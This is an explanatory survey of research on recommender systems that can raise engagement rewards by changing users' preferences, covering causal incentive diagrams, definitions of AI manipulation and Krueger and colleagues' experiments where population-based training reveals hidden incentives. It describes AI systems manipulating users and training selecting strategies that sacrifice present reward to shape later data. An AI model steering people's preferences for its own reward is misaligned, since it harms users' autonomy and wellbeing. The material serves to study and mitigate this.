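# Recommender systems that gain by changing users' preferences, and the definition of AI manipulation by incentives

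## How a recommender can earn more clicks by changing what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, posts, songs or news articles, to show a person and in what order. Recommenders arrange the feeds on Facebook and TikTok and choose the suggestions on Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. In most cases, the company records what people click, watch and share, and trains the system to show more of whatever draws those responses. Since the late 2010s, several machine learning researchers have pointed out that what people see can change what they later want. A system scored on clicks can therefore raise its score either by learning what people already want or by changing what they want to something easier to provide. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems come to behave in ways their designers did not intend, use this case to argue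 that a system could manipulate people without anyone planning it.

### The loop and its reward

Platforms build a feed in stages. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on authenticity, uses a description of the process by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The platform first removes or flags items that break its rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. A model scores each of these, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to keep one creator from filling the top of the feed. In the simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces, the predicted chance of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, while the predicted time spent on the item has a weight of 4. The formula then subtracts points for likely fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Because of these deductions, Thorburn,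 Bengani and Stray insist that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Research on preference change usually leaves out such deductions and treats recorded behaviour as the whole reward.

Engagement is the usual name for that recorded behaviour. Platforms have a commercial reason to reward it because, as *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) notes, they can sell advertising against it. In the paper's game-theoretic model, a group of users protests against the algorithm by submitting high ratings where they would otherwise have submitted zero. A platform whose payoff is the sum of all recorded ratings gains from the protest, even though those ratings don't reflect what the users want.

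Showing items and recording responses forms a loop. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how people's behaviour produces data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm affects what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. A recommender policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to show, given the user's history. Retraining changes the policy, which changes what people see, and the next batch of data comes from people who have already seen the previous policy's recommendations.

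On each turn of the loop, the system may learn something about the user or the user may change, and an observer cannot tell which happened from a rise in clicks alone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how learning can keep a feed narrow and then suddenly widen it. If a system rarely shows someone a category, it collects little evidence of whether that person likes it, so it continues to show it rarely. Temporarily showing the category more often supplies the missing evidence. The feed looks different afterwards because the system has updated its estimate of the person's taste, which may have been the same all along.

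Whether a recommender can gain by changing a user's preferences depends on how far ahead its training counts rewards. Engineers train a myopic system to maximize only the reward of the current step, such as a click on the item now on the screen. They train a long-horizon system to maximize total reward over many future steps, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that brought a higher total reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) described recommenders as traditionally myopic and long-term optimization as a growing trend. Pinterest has deployed rewards for later engagement and retention, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), but such rewards do not by themselves make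 a system plan a sequence of recommendations.

### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a recommender shows one user one item per round, on either topic A or topic C. The user clicks on C with probability 0.1 and, at first, on A with probability 0.4. Each time the recommender shows C, the user's probability of clicking on A in later rounds rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.7, whether or not the user clicks on C. The arithmetic is the same whether C is a short introduction to chess and A is a full-length game, or C is neighbourhood rumour and A is alarming crime news.

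Over ten rounds, a system that always shows A gets 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 expected clicks. A system that shows C three times and then A seven times gets 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.2. After three rounds, the second system is behind, with 0.3 expected clicks to the first system's 1.2. It then gains 0.3 per round on the first, draws level after round six and stays ahead for the remaining four rounds.

A myopic system never earns the extra clicks that come from changing what the user wants. In round one it shows A because 0.4 is higher than 0.1. The user's preferences are the same in round two, so it shows A again, and it does the same in every later round.

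| Showings of C before switching to A | Expected clicks over 4 rounds | Over 5 rounds | Over 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

The first time the system shows C, it loses 0.3 expected clicks in that round and gains 0.1 in every round that follows. With n rounds left, counting the present one, the later gain is 0.1 × (n − 1), so steering increases total expected clicks only if n is greater than four. Each further showing of C loses more, because the system gives up a better chance of a click on A each time. The second showing increases the total only with more than five rounds left, and the third only with more than six.

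The system needs records in which people who saw C early clicked more later, and a training objective that credits those later clicks to the earlier showing. The calculation doesn't refer to the user's mind or the user's good. But the example assumes that showing C changes the user by a known and fixed amount, which would be the hardest thing to establish on a real platform. A real system would have to find such an effect among everything else that changes people's clicks from day to day.

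### What "preference" means in these models

The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as a change of preference in a technical sense. In this literature, a preference is a hidden quantity that sets how likely a user is to choose each kind of content. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the item's value to the user. Among equally common items, the chance of choosing one is proportional to exp(β × value), where a larger β means that the user picks the highest-valued item more consistently. The recommender has data on the choices but not on u. An induced preference shift is a change in u that the recommender causes through what it shows. Carroll and colleagues list this notion of preference among the limitations of their work, calling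 it "a latent for instantaneous behavior" that is poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences.

In ordinary speech, "what people want" covers much more. Brown relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people simply have, and second-order desires, which they endorse on reflection. For example, someone can want to keep scrolling but wish they didn't want to. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences, and add that people also care how their preferences came about. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that, without normative assumptions, an observer of someone's behaviour cannot work out both what that person prefers and how rationally they act on it. If someone watches forty clips after midnight, the log is the same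 whether they loved the clips or failed to stop.

There is reason to suspect that clicks lean towards the second kind of case. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more uniform across people than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour models those reactions best. The argument is theoretical and draws on earlier studies, without new measurements. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of users whose preferences are inconsistent. In the model, people can spend a long time on a platform and get very little out of it, and changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. More engagement leaves users happier or less happy depending on which way the content changes.

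*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news service had declared in their profiles with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, but that category carried, on average, only about 14% of the weight in their profiles. The comparison shows that declared interests and clicks differ. It does not show which is the better guide to what users want, because people also misreport their preferences, and ticking a box in a profile takes little thought.

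A shift in u is therefore not harmful in itself. Someone who learns to enjoy chess, for example, has had their u shift. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learning algorithms that change their own input data. They say they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They object to a system that raises its score by changing people when its designers meant it to predict them.

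### Albanie and colleagues, and Russell

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017), an early statement of this worry, describes running a social network feed as a reinforcement learning problem. The state includes an estimate of the user's mental state, each action shows the user some content, and the reward comes from engagement and, through it, profit. The paper argues by analogy with a system trained to play an Atari boxing game, which learned to trap its opponent in a corner by exploiting a weakness in the game's design. A sufficiently sophisticated feed algorithm might find comparable weaknesses in people. In one hypothetical case, an algorithm sells more energy drinks by gradually disturbing a user's sleep.

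Albanie and colleagues argued that this kind of manipulation was feasible with the technology of the time and might arise "without the intention of the network operator", but they ran no experiment. But their definition of manipulation requires "deliberately influencing a person's behaviour", so a strategy the operator did not intend fits it only if an algorithm can act deliberately.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the opening chapter of *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, Russell (2019) writes that social media feed algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He argues that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like. People with more extreme political views tend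 to be more predictable in what they click, he continues, and the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximize its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Russell writes all of this in the present tense, as a description of what feeds do, but his support is weaker than his wording suggests. For the claim about extreme views, he offers the remark that it is hard to imagine a category of articles that only die-hard centrists would click on. In the endnote to the central sentence, he gives no data but describes which algorithms would have the effect. He writes that simple supervised learning may not, unless a company combines it with A/B testing (trying versions on live users and keeping the better one). Reinforcement learning and bandit algorithms, which try out options and shift towards those that do better, will have the effect if they represent the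 user's state or history. Russell is therefore arguing from how learning algorithms work, without measuring their effect on users. His argument also somewhat overstates what bandits would do, since in the A-and-C example a bandit trained only on the current click would settle on A.

Russell repeated the charge in his BBC Reith Lectures, where he ranked social media algorithms above any dictator in history at changing what people take in, according to *Social media*, a trade-press article in Computing. But he also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which says that the degree of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

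Carroll and colleagues describe preferences that are easier to satisfy, either because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. This explains the extra clicks better than predictability does, since a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable. Predictability is rewarded in itself only when the system is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, which is the case Krueger and colleagues start from.

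Readers soon asked Russell's supporters for evidence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but doubted that existing ones did. The post argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be small compared with the noise in the data and the gain from showing people what they already like. It also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them new information. Someone who discovers a channel will click on its later videos, which makes their behaviour more predictable without changing their tastes.

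In a second forum discussion, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one participant thought the interesting part of Russell's claim was that the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". Another replied that intention doesn't matter if changing preferences happens to be a good way to reduce the training loss, the error that training is meant to minimize. A useful test that came out of the discussion is to ask whether training would have selected the same model if extreme content did not make anyone's views more predictable. It might well have, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks, and in that case the change in users is a by-product. Topic C is different because, without its effect on later clicks, a long-horizon system would have no reason to show it.

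So C is in the feed because of its effect on the user, even though no engineer chose it for that purpose and the system doesn't need a concept of a user. Franklin (2022) observes in a set of slides that changes in user preferences favour the system's owners even when the changes are unintended. Does a system that gains in this way manipulate users, even if nobody meant it to?

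## How an incentive to change users is defined, and what it adds to a definition of manipulation

Whether a recommender system manipulates users by changing their preferences depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that even when both parties are human. Machine learning researchers have mostly started from a narrower question, whether changing the user would raise the system's reward. If it would, they say the system has an incentive to change the user. "Incentive" here describes how engineers have set up the training and doesn't imply that the system wants or understands anything.

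### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call the incentive revealed if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would come to produce the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The trained system pursues the incentive if it produces the behaviour.

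In the A-and-C example, showing C early raises expected clicks over ten rounds from 4.0 to as much as 5.2, so an incentive to change the user is present. This incentive is hidden from a myopic system, however long engineers train it. Training can reveal the incentive to a long-horizon system, but the system may still not pursue it if C rarely appeared in its training records.

Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender that could predict clicks better by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Even when training reveals that incentive, the system may not pursue it. It may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away, or the system may gain more by improving its predictions.

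An observer who sees that a system never shows C therefore can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the system has not learned to pursue it. The difference matters once engineers change the training. If they lengthen the horizon, or add an outer process that keeps whichever versions of the system did best over a month, they may reveal an incentive that was already present, even without changing the reward.

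Krueger and colleagues add in a footnote that a system without an incentive to change people's preferences is different from a system with an incentive to preserve them. The second system would lose reward whenever a user's tastes changed, so it would have an incentive to keep a promising chess beginner away from chess, or to withhold a good argument from someone it might persuade. They often prefer the first kind of system. But removing or hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, so such a system may still change its users by accident.

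### A recommender as a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding where such incentives can arise, using a diagram of the system and its surroundings. The diagram, called a causal influence diagram, has a square for each decision the system makes, a diamond for each quantity it is trained to maximize and a circle for every other variable. An arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. An arrow into a decision means the system has the value of that variable when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

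Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew such a diagram for a media recommender. S1 is the record of the user's recent behaviour, such as the number of clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. An arrow runs from S1 to D1, the decision about what to recommend, and arrows run from both to S2, the record after the user has responded. The reward R1 comes from comparing S1 with S2, which shows whether the recommendation succeeded. The pattern repeats with D2, S3 and R2.

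This first version leaves out the user's mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the example of two students, Alice and Bob, to show why that is a mistake. Both have just joined a platform, and both have clicked on the same three recommended articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on a later article about federal politics.

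The diagram therefore needs another variable, θ, for the interests that the record doesn't capture. θ1 has an arrow to S2, because interests affect how the user responds, but none to D1, because the system cannot observe θ1. A final arrow runs from D1 to θ2, since what people read may change what interests them. Kasirzadeh and Evans leave open how large this effect is and what form it takes.

A recommendation can now lead to reward by more than one route. On the route D1 → S2 → R1, the system shows something the user already likes and gets the click, as its designers intended. On the route D1 → θ2 → S3 → R2, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which makes a later, rewarded click more likely. In the running example, D1 is the choice to show C, and θ2 includes the probability of a click on A, which has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. S3 records the click on A, and R2 is the reward for it.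 A myopic system chooses D1 only for its effect on R1, and the route through θ2 does not lead to R1.

### What an instrumental control incentive is

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its influence on that variable is useful as a means to reward. Informally, they ask whether it would matter if the system could choose this influence separately from its decision's other effects. Formally, let U be the total reward, X the variable, o what the system observes, and X_d the value X would take if the system made decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

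The definition covers a single decision, so in this example the system chooses only the first item and shows A in all nine later rounds. Showing C first brings 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6 expected clicks, and showing A first brings 4.0, so the optimal choice is C. If the system still showed C first, but the user had the preferences that showing A would have left them with, the total would fall to 0.1 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.7. Because 3.7 differs from 4.6, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences. If only the first click counted, there would be no such incentive, because this change in preferences would not affect the total.

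If the example is shortened to three rounds, showing A first brings 1.2 clicks and showing C first brings only 1.1, so the best policy leaves the user's preferences unchanged. But if the user saw A in round one and somehow acquired the preferences that C would have produced, the total would be 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. This meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive, even though an optimal system never shows C. Such an incentive therefore shows that control over a variable would be useful, but not that it is worth what the system must give up to get it.

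Everitt and colleagues also prove that, in a diagram with one decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. If there is no such path, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are. A path means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, though the real numbers may not. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "instrumental control incentive" more loosely, to mean the path itself.

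The theorem does not measure the strength of an incentive, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show whether a system would gain more by steering users or by learning their existing tastes. The person drawing the diagram must also know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues say this knowledge often follows from the design of the system and its objective. That is true of the arrows into the reward, which engineers create themselves, but the arrow from recommendations to interests is a claim about users that has to be supported by evidence from people.

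The definition excludes side effects. If alarming crime news gets the most clicks tonight and also makes a user sleep badly, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's sleep unless sleep affects later reward.

### When user tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans build their account of user tampering on these ideas. They write that a system has an instrumental goal to influence a variable if it can do so and doing so increases its expected reward. In their first definition, user tampering is learnable for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at any point in time. This is a fact about the system's situation, and the system may never learn to take advantage of it.

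The second definition compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if the two policies recommend different things in at least one state. This is a precise version of the test that came out of the forum discussion of Russell's claim.

The table applies these criteria to the running example, assuming training has run long enough to find the best policy. User tampering is classed as learnable only if steering the user gains more reward than it loses, which fits Kasirzadeh and Evans's remark that the system must be able to boost its expected reward by influencing the user. The table also includes a user who gets tired of A.

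| Version of the example | Instrumental control incentive on preferences | User tampering learnable | User tampering exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon system, ten rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-horizon system, three rounds | Yes | No | No |
| Myopic system | No | No | No |
| Myopic system, user who tires of A | No | No | Yes |

In the ten-round version, the system shows C in the first round. If C had no effect on the user, the same training would produce a system that always showed A. This difference in the first round is enough to meet the definition of an incentive to change the user.

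The case of the user who tires of A shows a flaw in the second definition. Suppose this user clicks on A with probability 0.4 when it is fresh but only 0.1 right after seeing it, and recovers interest after one round without it. A harmless topic B always gets a click with probability 0.3. A myopic system that has learned this pattern alternates between A and B, because B is more likely to get a click right after A has been shown. If recommendations didn't affect preferences, the user would never tire of A and the system would always show it. Because the two policies differ, the system exploits user tampering under the definition as written, even though it gains nothing from changing the user and is only responding to boredom that it has caused.

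Kasirzadeh and Evans write that user tampering must be learnable before it can occur in a learned policy, but this case shows that their second definition doesn't guarantee that it is learnable. Requiring both definitions would exclude the myopic system, but not a long-horizon system that stops showing A for a while before the user tires of it, since that system acts on the user's preferences to get later clicks. A radio programmer who avoids playing a hit every hour does much the same.

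Random variation can also satisfy the second definition. Suppose that A and B both get a click with probability 0.4 and neither affects the user. One training run may settle on A and another on B, and the definition is met if the policies differ in a single state. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their own simulated recommender several times and report that it kept converging on the same policy "with small natural variations". Read literally, the definition does not distinguish such variations from tampering. A better test would be to train many systems in each world and check whether recommendations differ more between worlds than between runs in the same world. Krueger and colleagues already have a safeguard of this kind, because they count an incentive as revealed only if the system learns the behaviour more often than chance.

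The definition can also miss large effects. If crime news gets the most clicks today and makes a user more fearful for years, a system may recommend it in both worlds, which would make the two policies identical.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it. A recommender that shows C changes the person who clicks, while its scoring rule, including the value of a click, stays the same.

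### Benefit, intent, covertness and harm

None of these criteria distinguishes a chess lesson from a frightening rumour, because the numbers are the same for both. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed a definition of manipulation that does, for systems that act only by producing text. A system's message is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if the response happened because the message did at least one of three things: bypassed the person's rational deliberation, gave the person a faulty mental state, or put the person under pressure by attaching a penalty to refusal.

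The benefit condition comes from their definition of deception, which they adapted from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki's work on animal signals. For an AI system, benefit can mean higher reward or lower loss. Biologists have to judge benefit to an animal by its evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, whereas the designers of an AI system know its objective. The condition also separates manipulation from error. A system may mislead someone by chance, and designers will never eliminate every such error. But when misleading messages bring the system reward, designers can change what it is rewarded for.

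The definition applies fairly easily to recommenders. If C is an introduction to chess, the system benefits from the later clicks, but the recommendation is not manipulative, because the user has reasoned normally, has come to like a game and faces no penalty for ignoring it. If C is neighbourhood rumour that leaves the user with an exaggerated fear of crime, the recommendation is manipulative, because the fear is a faulty mental state. The definition does not require the system to have an intention. Kenton and colleagues admit that it is broad enough to include a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief, and they accept this because they would rather know about such behaviour than overlook it.

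*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats the incentive as one of four components that definitions of manipulation draw on, along with intent, covertness and harm. The paper does not combine the four into a new definition, and it finds problems with measuring each one.

They say a system has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to exclude one-off accidents, such as those that happen while a system tries random actions. They suggest that one way to look for intent is to ask whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition is nearly the same test, limited to effects on preferences, so it is closer to a test of intent than to a test of incentives. *Experiments with Detecting and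 Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) also defines intention through behaviour in a causal model. It defines deception as one agent intentionally causing another's decision, where the second agent holds a false belief that the first does not share.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Most users of a feed know that an algorithm chose its contents, but few could say what it rewards. It is unclear how unaware users must be for the influence to count as manipulation.

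Deciding whether a user was harmed requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Using the user's initial state as the baseline would make every lasting change a harm, including learning something from the news. Using what would have happened without the recommender leaves the baseline unclear, because the user might have had a chronological feed, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all.

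Definitions from 2025 and 2026 rely mostly on these other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires the manipulator to deliberately circumvent or weaken the target's capacity to reason. This rules out the recommender that nobody intended to be manipulative if "deliberately" implies a conscious purpose, but the recommender may still qualify if the word means only that the influence is systematic.

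Other recent work judges influence by whose interests it serves. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, applies a similar test to manipulation. It classifies manipulation as intentional when designers build a goal such as maximizing engagement into the system. AI safety researchers usually describe the same situation as manipulation without intent. The two descriptions differ on how much responsibility a designer takes on by choosing the reward.

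A philosophical alternative requires neither an intention to harm nor a gain from changing anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies Klenk's indifference view, on which an influence is manipulative if it is aimed at being effective but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. A recommender that selects for clicks seems to meet this condition however far ahead it optimizes. The view would therefore cover a myopic feed, which has no incentive to change its users, and arguably the chess lesson too, if the system chose it only for the clicks.

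### Whether a definition of manipulation should include an incentive

A definition of manipulation that includes an incentive is easier to apply to recommenders than to language models. A recommender's reward is explicit, since someone at the company has written down how many points a click or a like is worth. This advantage is smaller on real platforms than in theoretical models of recommenders, because the real scoring formulas have many terms and outsiders rarely see them in full. For language models, Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to Kenton and colleagues that a system's incentives can't be identified from its objective alone, because a language model can learn manipulative phrasing from the text it imitates. A recommender also deals with the same person many times, and no system can make someone addicted with a single recommendation. The click probabilities and the reward are enough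 to explain why C appears in the feed, so nobody has to settle whether the system has intentions.

The best argument for an incentive condition is that it identifies behaviour that training will tend to produce again. If a system gains from misleading users, each round of training will push it towards doing so, whereas a system that misleads one user by chance may never do it again. Krueger and colleagues point out that managing incentives can also discourage all strategies that rely on changing preferences, including those that no engineer has thought of. And designers can examine incentives before releasing a system, when there are no affected users to study.

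Carroll, Chan and colleagues reply that manipulation doesn't require an incentive. Their example is a system with random initial settings, which could, by an extremely unlikely accident, behave in a highly manipulative way before any training. Kenton and colleagues would call this an error, which is an adequate answer for designers. Imitation is a harder case for their definition. A language model that has learned from novels and advertisements may make a user feel guilty for ending a conversation. Reproducing such text lowered the model's loss in training, so there was an incentive for it in the sense that Carroll, Chan and colleagues use. But the user's response never affected that loss, so the system gains nothing from it, and by Kenton and colleagues' definition the guilt-tripping isn't manipulation. That is hard to accept, because the user's experience is the same whether or not the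 system benefits.

A definition meant to protect people has good reason to consider effects, and European law partly does so. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. Incentives can still matter as evidence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can have an incentive to manipulate because of the character its designer gave it, and that incentives and intentions can be attributed to a system based on its foreseeable effects.

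Another objection is to the way Kasirzadeh and Evans separate the user's interests from recorded behaviour. They regard routes to reward that pass only through recorded behaviour as safe, but Franklin and colleagues cite research in which behaviour creates new preferences. If clicking on chess videos is part of how someone comes to like chess, the diagram needs an arrow from recorded behaviour to later interests. Any recommendation that earns a click then also has a route to reward through preferences, and designers cannot block that route without interfering with the ordinary route through clicks.

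Carroll, Chan and colleagues extend the objection, arguing that people's beliefs and preferences may have no clear boundary between them and that an AI system may represent the world in terms that match neither. The system might then change someone's mind through planning that a researcher would not recognize as aimed at doing so.

Numbering the variables by time partly answers this objection, because it allows behaviour and preferences to affect each other without creating a loop. Adding arrows to a diagram also never removes a path, so the conclusion that a long-horizon recommender could gain by changing its users still holds if the mind is more complicated than the diagram shows. Carroll, Chan and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained systems, will help to identify the variables that a system actually uses. They mention game-playing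 systems whose internal activity tracked important features of the game, such as the status of a flag. But the objection still weakens the claim that a particular route is safe, because that claim depends on having drawn every arrow and separated the variables correctly.

An incentive condition alone also covers benign influence. For example, a tutoring system that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, and would be useless without that incentive. Users can even ask for such influence, as when they request a feed that will get them interested in mathematics.

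Finally, an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. This can happen when data or training is limited, or when the system learns a policy that is good enough without pursuing the incentive. Those who favour the condition can accept this and treat an incentive as a reason to investigate a system, then judge whether it manipulates by what it does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues, who raise the objection, still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. A diagram does not show how large that share is, or whether a particular learning algorithm will find an incentive that is present. To test the latter, Krueger and colleagues trained several algorithms in environments simple enough for a revealed incentive to show up in behaviour.

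## Tests of whether a learning algorithm acts on the incentive

Recommendations can affect who keeps using a platform and what those people click on. Engineers who train a recommender to predict clicks usually assume instead that its data come from a population that stays the same whatever the system shows. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own outputs. Snow changes the data for a crash-prediction system trained in summer, but this isn't ADS, because the system's outputs didn't cause the snow.

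Designers sometimes want ADS. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so fewer of the crashes it predicts happen. ADS can also do harm without improving the system's score. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a lower pneumonia risk for patients with asthma, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively, it would make the prediction false and endanger the patients. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, had already presented the problem using content recommendation as the example.

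ADS can take two forms in a recommender. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of users. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, and its predictions may then improve because the remaining readers are more alike. Concept shift is a change in what a given user clicks on. Krueger and colleagues cite a finding by Pennycook and colleagues that a single exposure to a fake news story made people more likely to believe it, and they presume that exposure also increases interest in such stories. The A-and-C example is concept shift because the same user becomes more likely to click on A.

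### Population-Based Training

An incentive to cause either kind of shift should be hidden from a myopic learner. Krueger and colleagues asked whether it would stay hidden under meta-learning, in which an inner loop trains the system and an outer loop compares the results and adjusts how the inner loop learns. Engineers use meta-learning to choose settings like the learning rate, which controls how much a system changes after each example.

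Most of the experiments used Population-Based Training (PBT) as the outer loop, which trains a group of learners in parallel. After a fixed number of inner-loop steps, called the interval, PBT scores every learner, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then makes small random changes to the learners' settings. The copies include the learners' parameters, the numbers that determine what a system does, so PBT can spread a behaviour directly, many times in one training run. Most meta-learning methods have less control over the outcome, so a failure under PBT does not show that a method that only adjusts the learning rate would also fail.

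Krueger and colleagues call their two simplest environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. In each one, a learner can accept a worse result now to get a better one at the next step. It passes if it chooses the better immediate result and fails if it accepts the worse one.

### Predicting badly to make the next step easier

In the prediction test, a system predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at each step without being given any information. The number y₂ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance depends on what the system predicted for y₂ at the previous step. If that prediction was above 0.5, y₁ is exactly 0. Otherwise, its variance is σ².

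The system's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction at any one step is 0 for both numbers. If the system predicts p for y₂ instead, its expected squared error on that number is E[(y₂ − p)²] = 1 + p². Predicting just above 0.5 therefore adds slightly more than 0.25 to the error, but reduces the expected error on y₁ at the next step from σ² to 0. This lowers the total error if there is a next step and σ² is greater than the added error. If σ² is 1, for example, a system that always predicts 0 has an average total error of 2 per step, compared with about 1.25 for one that always predicts just above 0.5 for y₂.

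Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a system, moves the prediction for y₂ towards the number that has just appeared. On average, this pulls the prediction back to 0, because the update doesn't take into account that a prediction above 0.5 lowers the error on the next y₁. PBT scores each learner on its error at the last step of the interval. Since the numbers are random, some learner's prediction for y₂ will occasionally drift above 0.5. If this happens one step before the scoring, y₁ is easy for that learner to predict at the scored step, and PBT may replace a learner that predicts correctly with a copy of it.

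### A game against one's past self

The other unit test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the test, a single learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. The table gives its reward.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
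|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did before, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating resembles showing C in the running example, because it gives up some reward now and improves what comes later. But a myopic learner passes the test by defecting, even though defecting earns less in the long run.

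The learner's policy is a single number, its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, and gave future rewards no weight. They also ran versions in which cooperating left the current reward unchanged or increased it. These versions helped them distinguish a tendency to act for later reward from cooperation caused by chance or poor training.

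Without an outer loop, learners almost always passed both tests. With PBT they often failed, although the loss and the rewards were unchanged. Krueger and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma test with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and PBT led to cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that does exceptionally well by cooperating, and a shorter interval gives PBT more chances to copy it.

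PBT produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step. With longer intervals, the outer loop judges a learner over several steps and can therefore reward an early sacrifice, but this doesn't explain the single-step result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT was also selecting on a correlation. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it is more likely to be in the better row of the table when PBT scores it.

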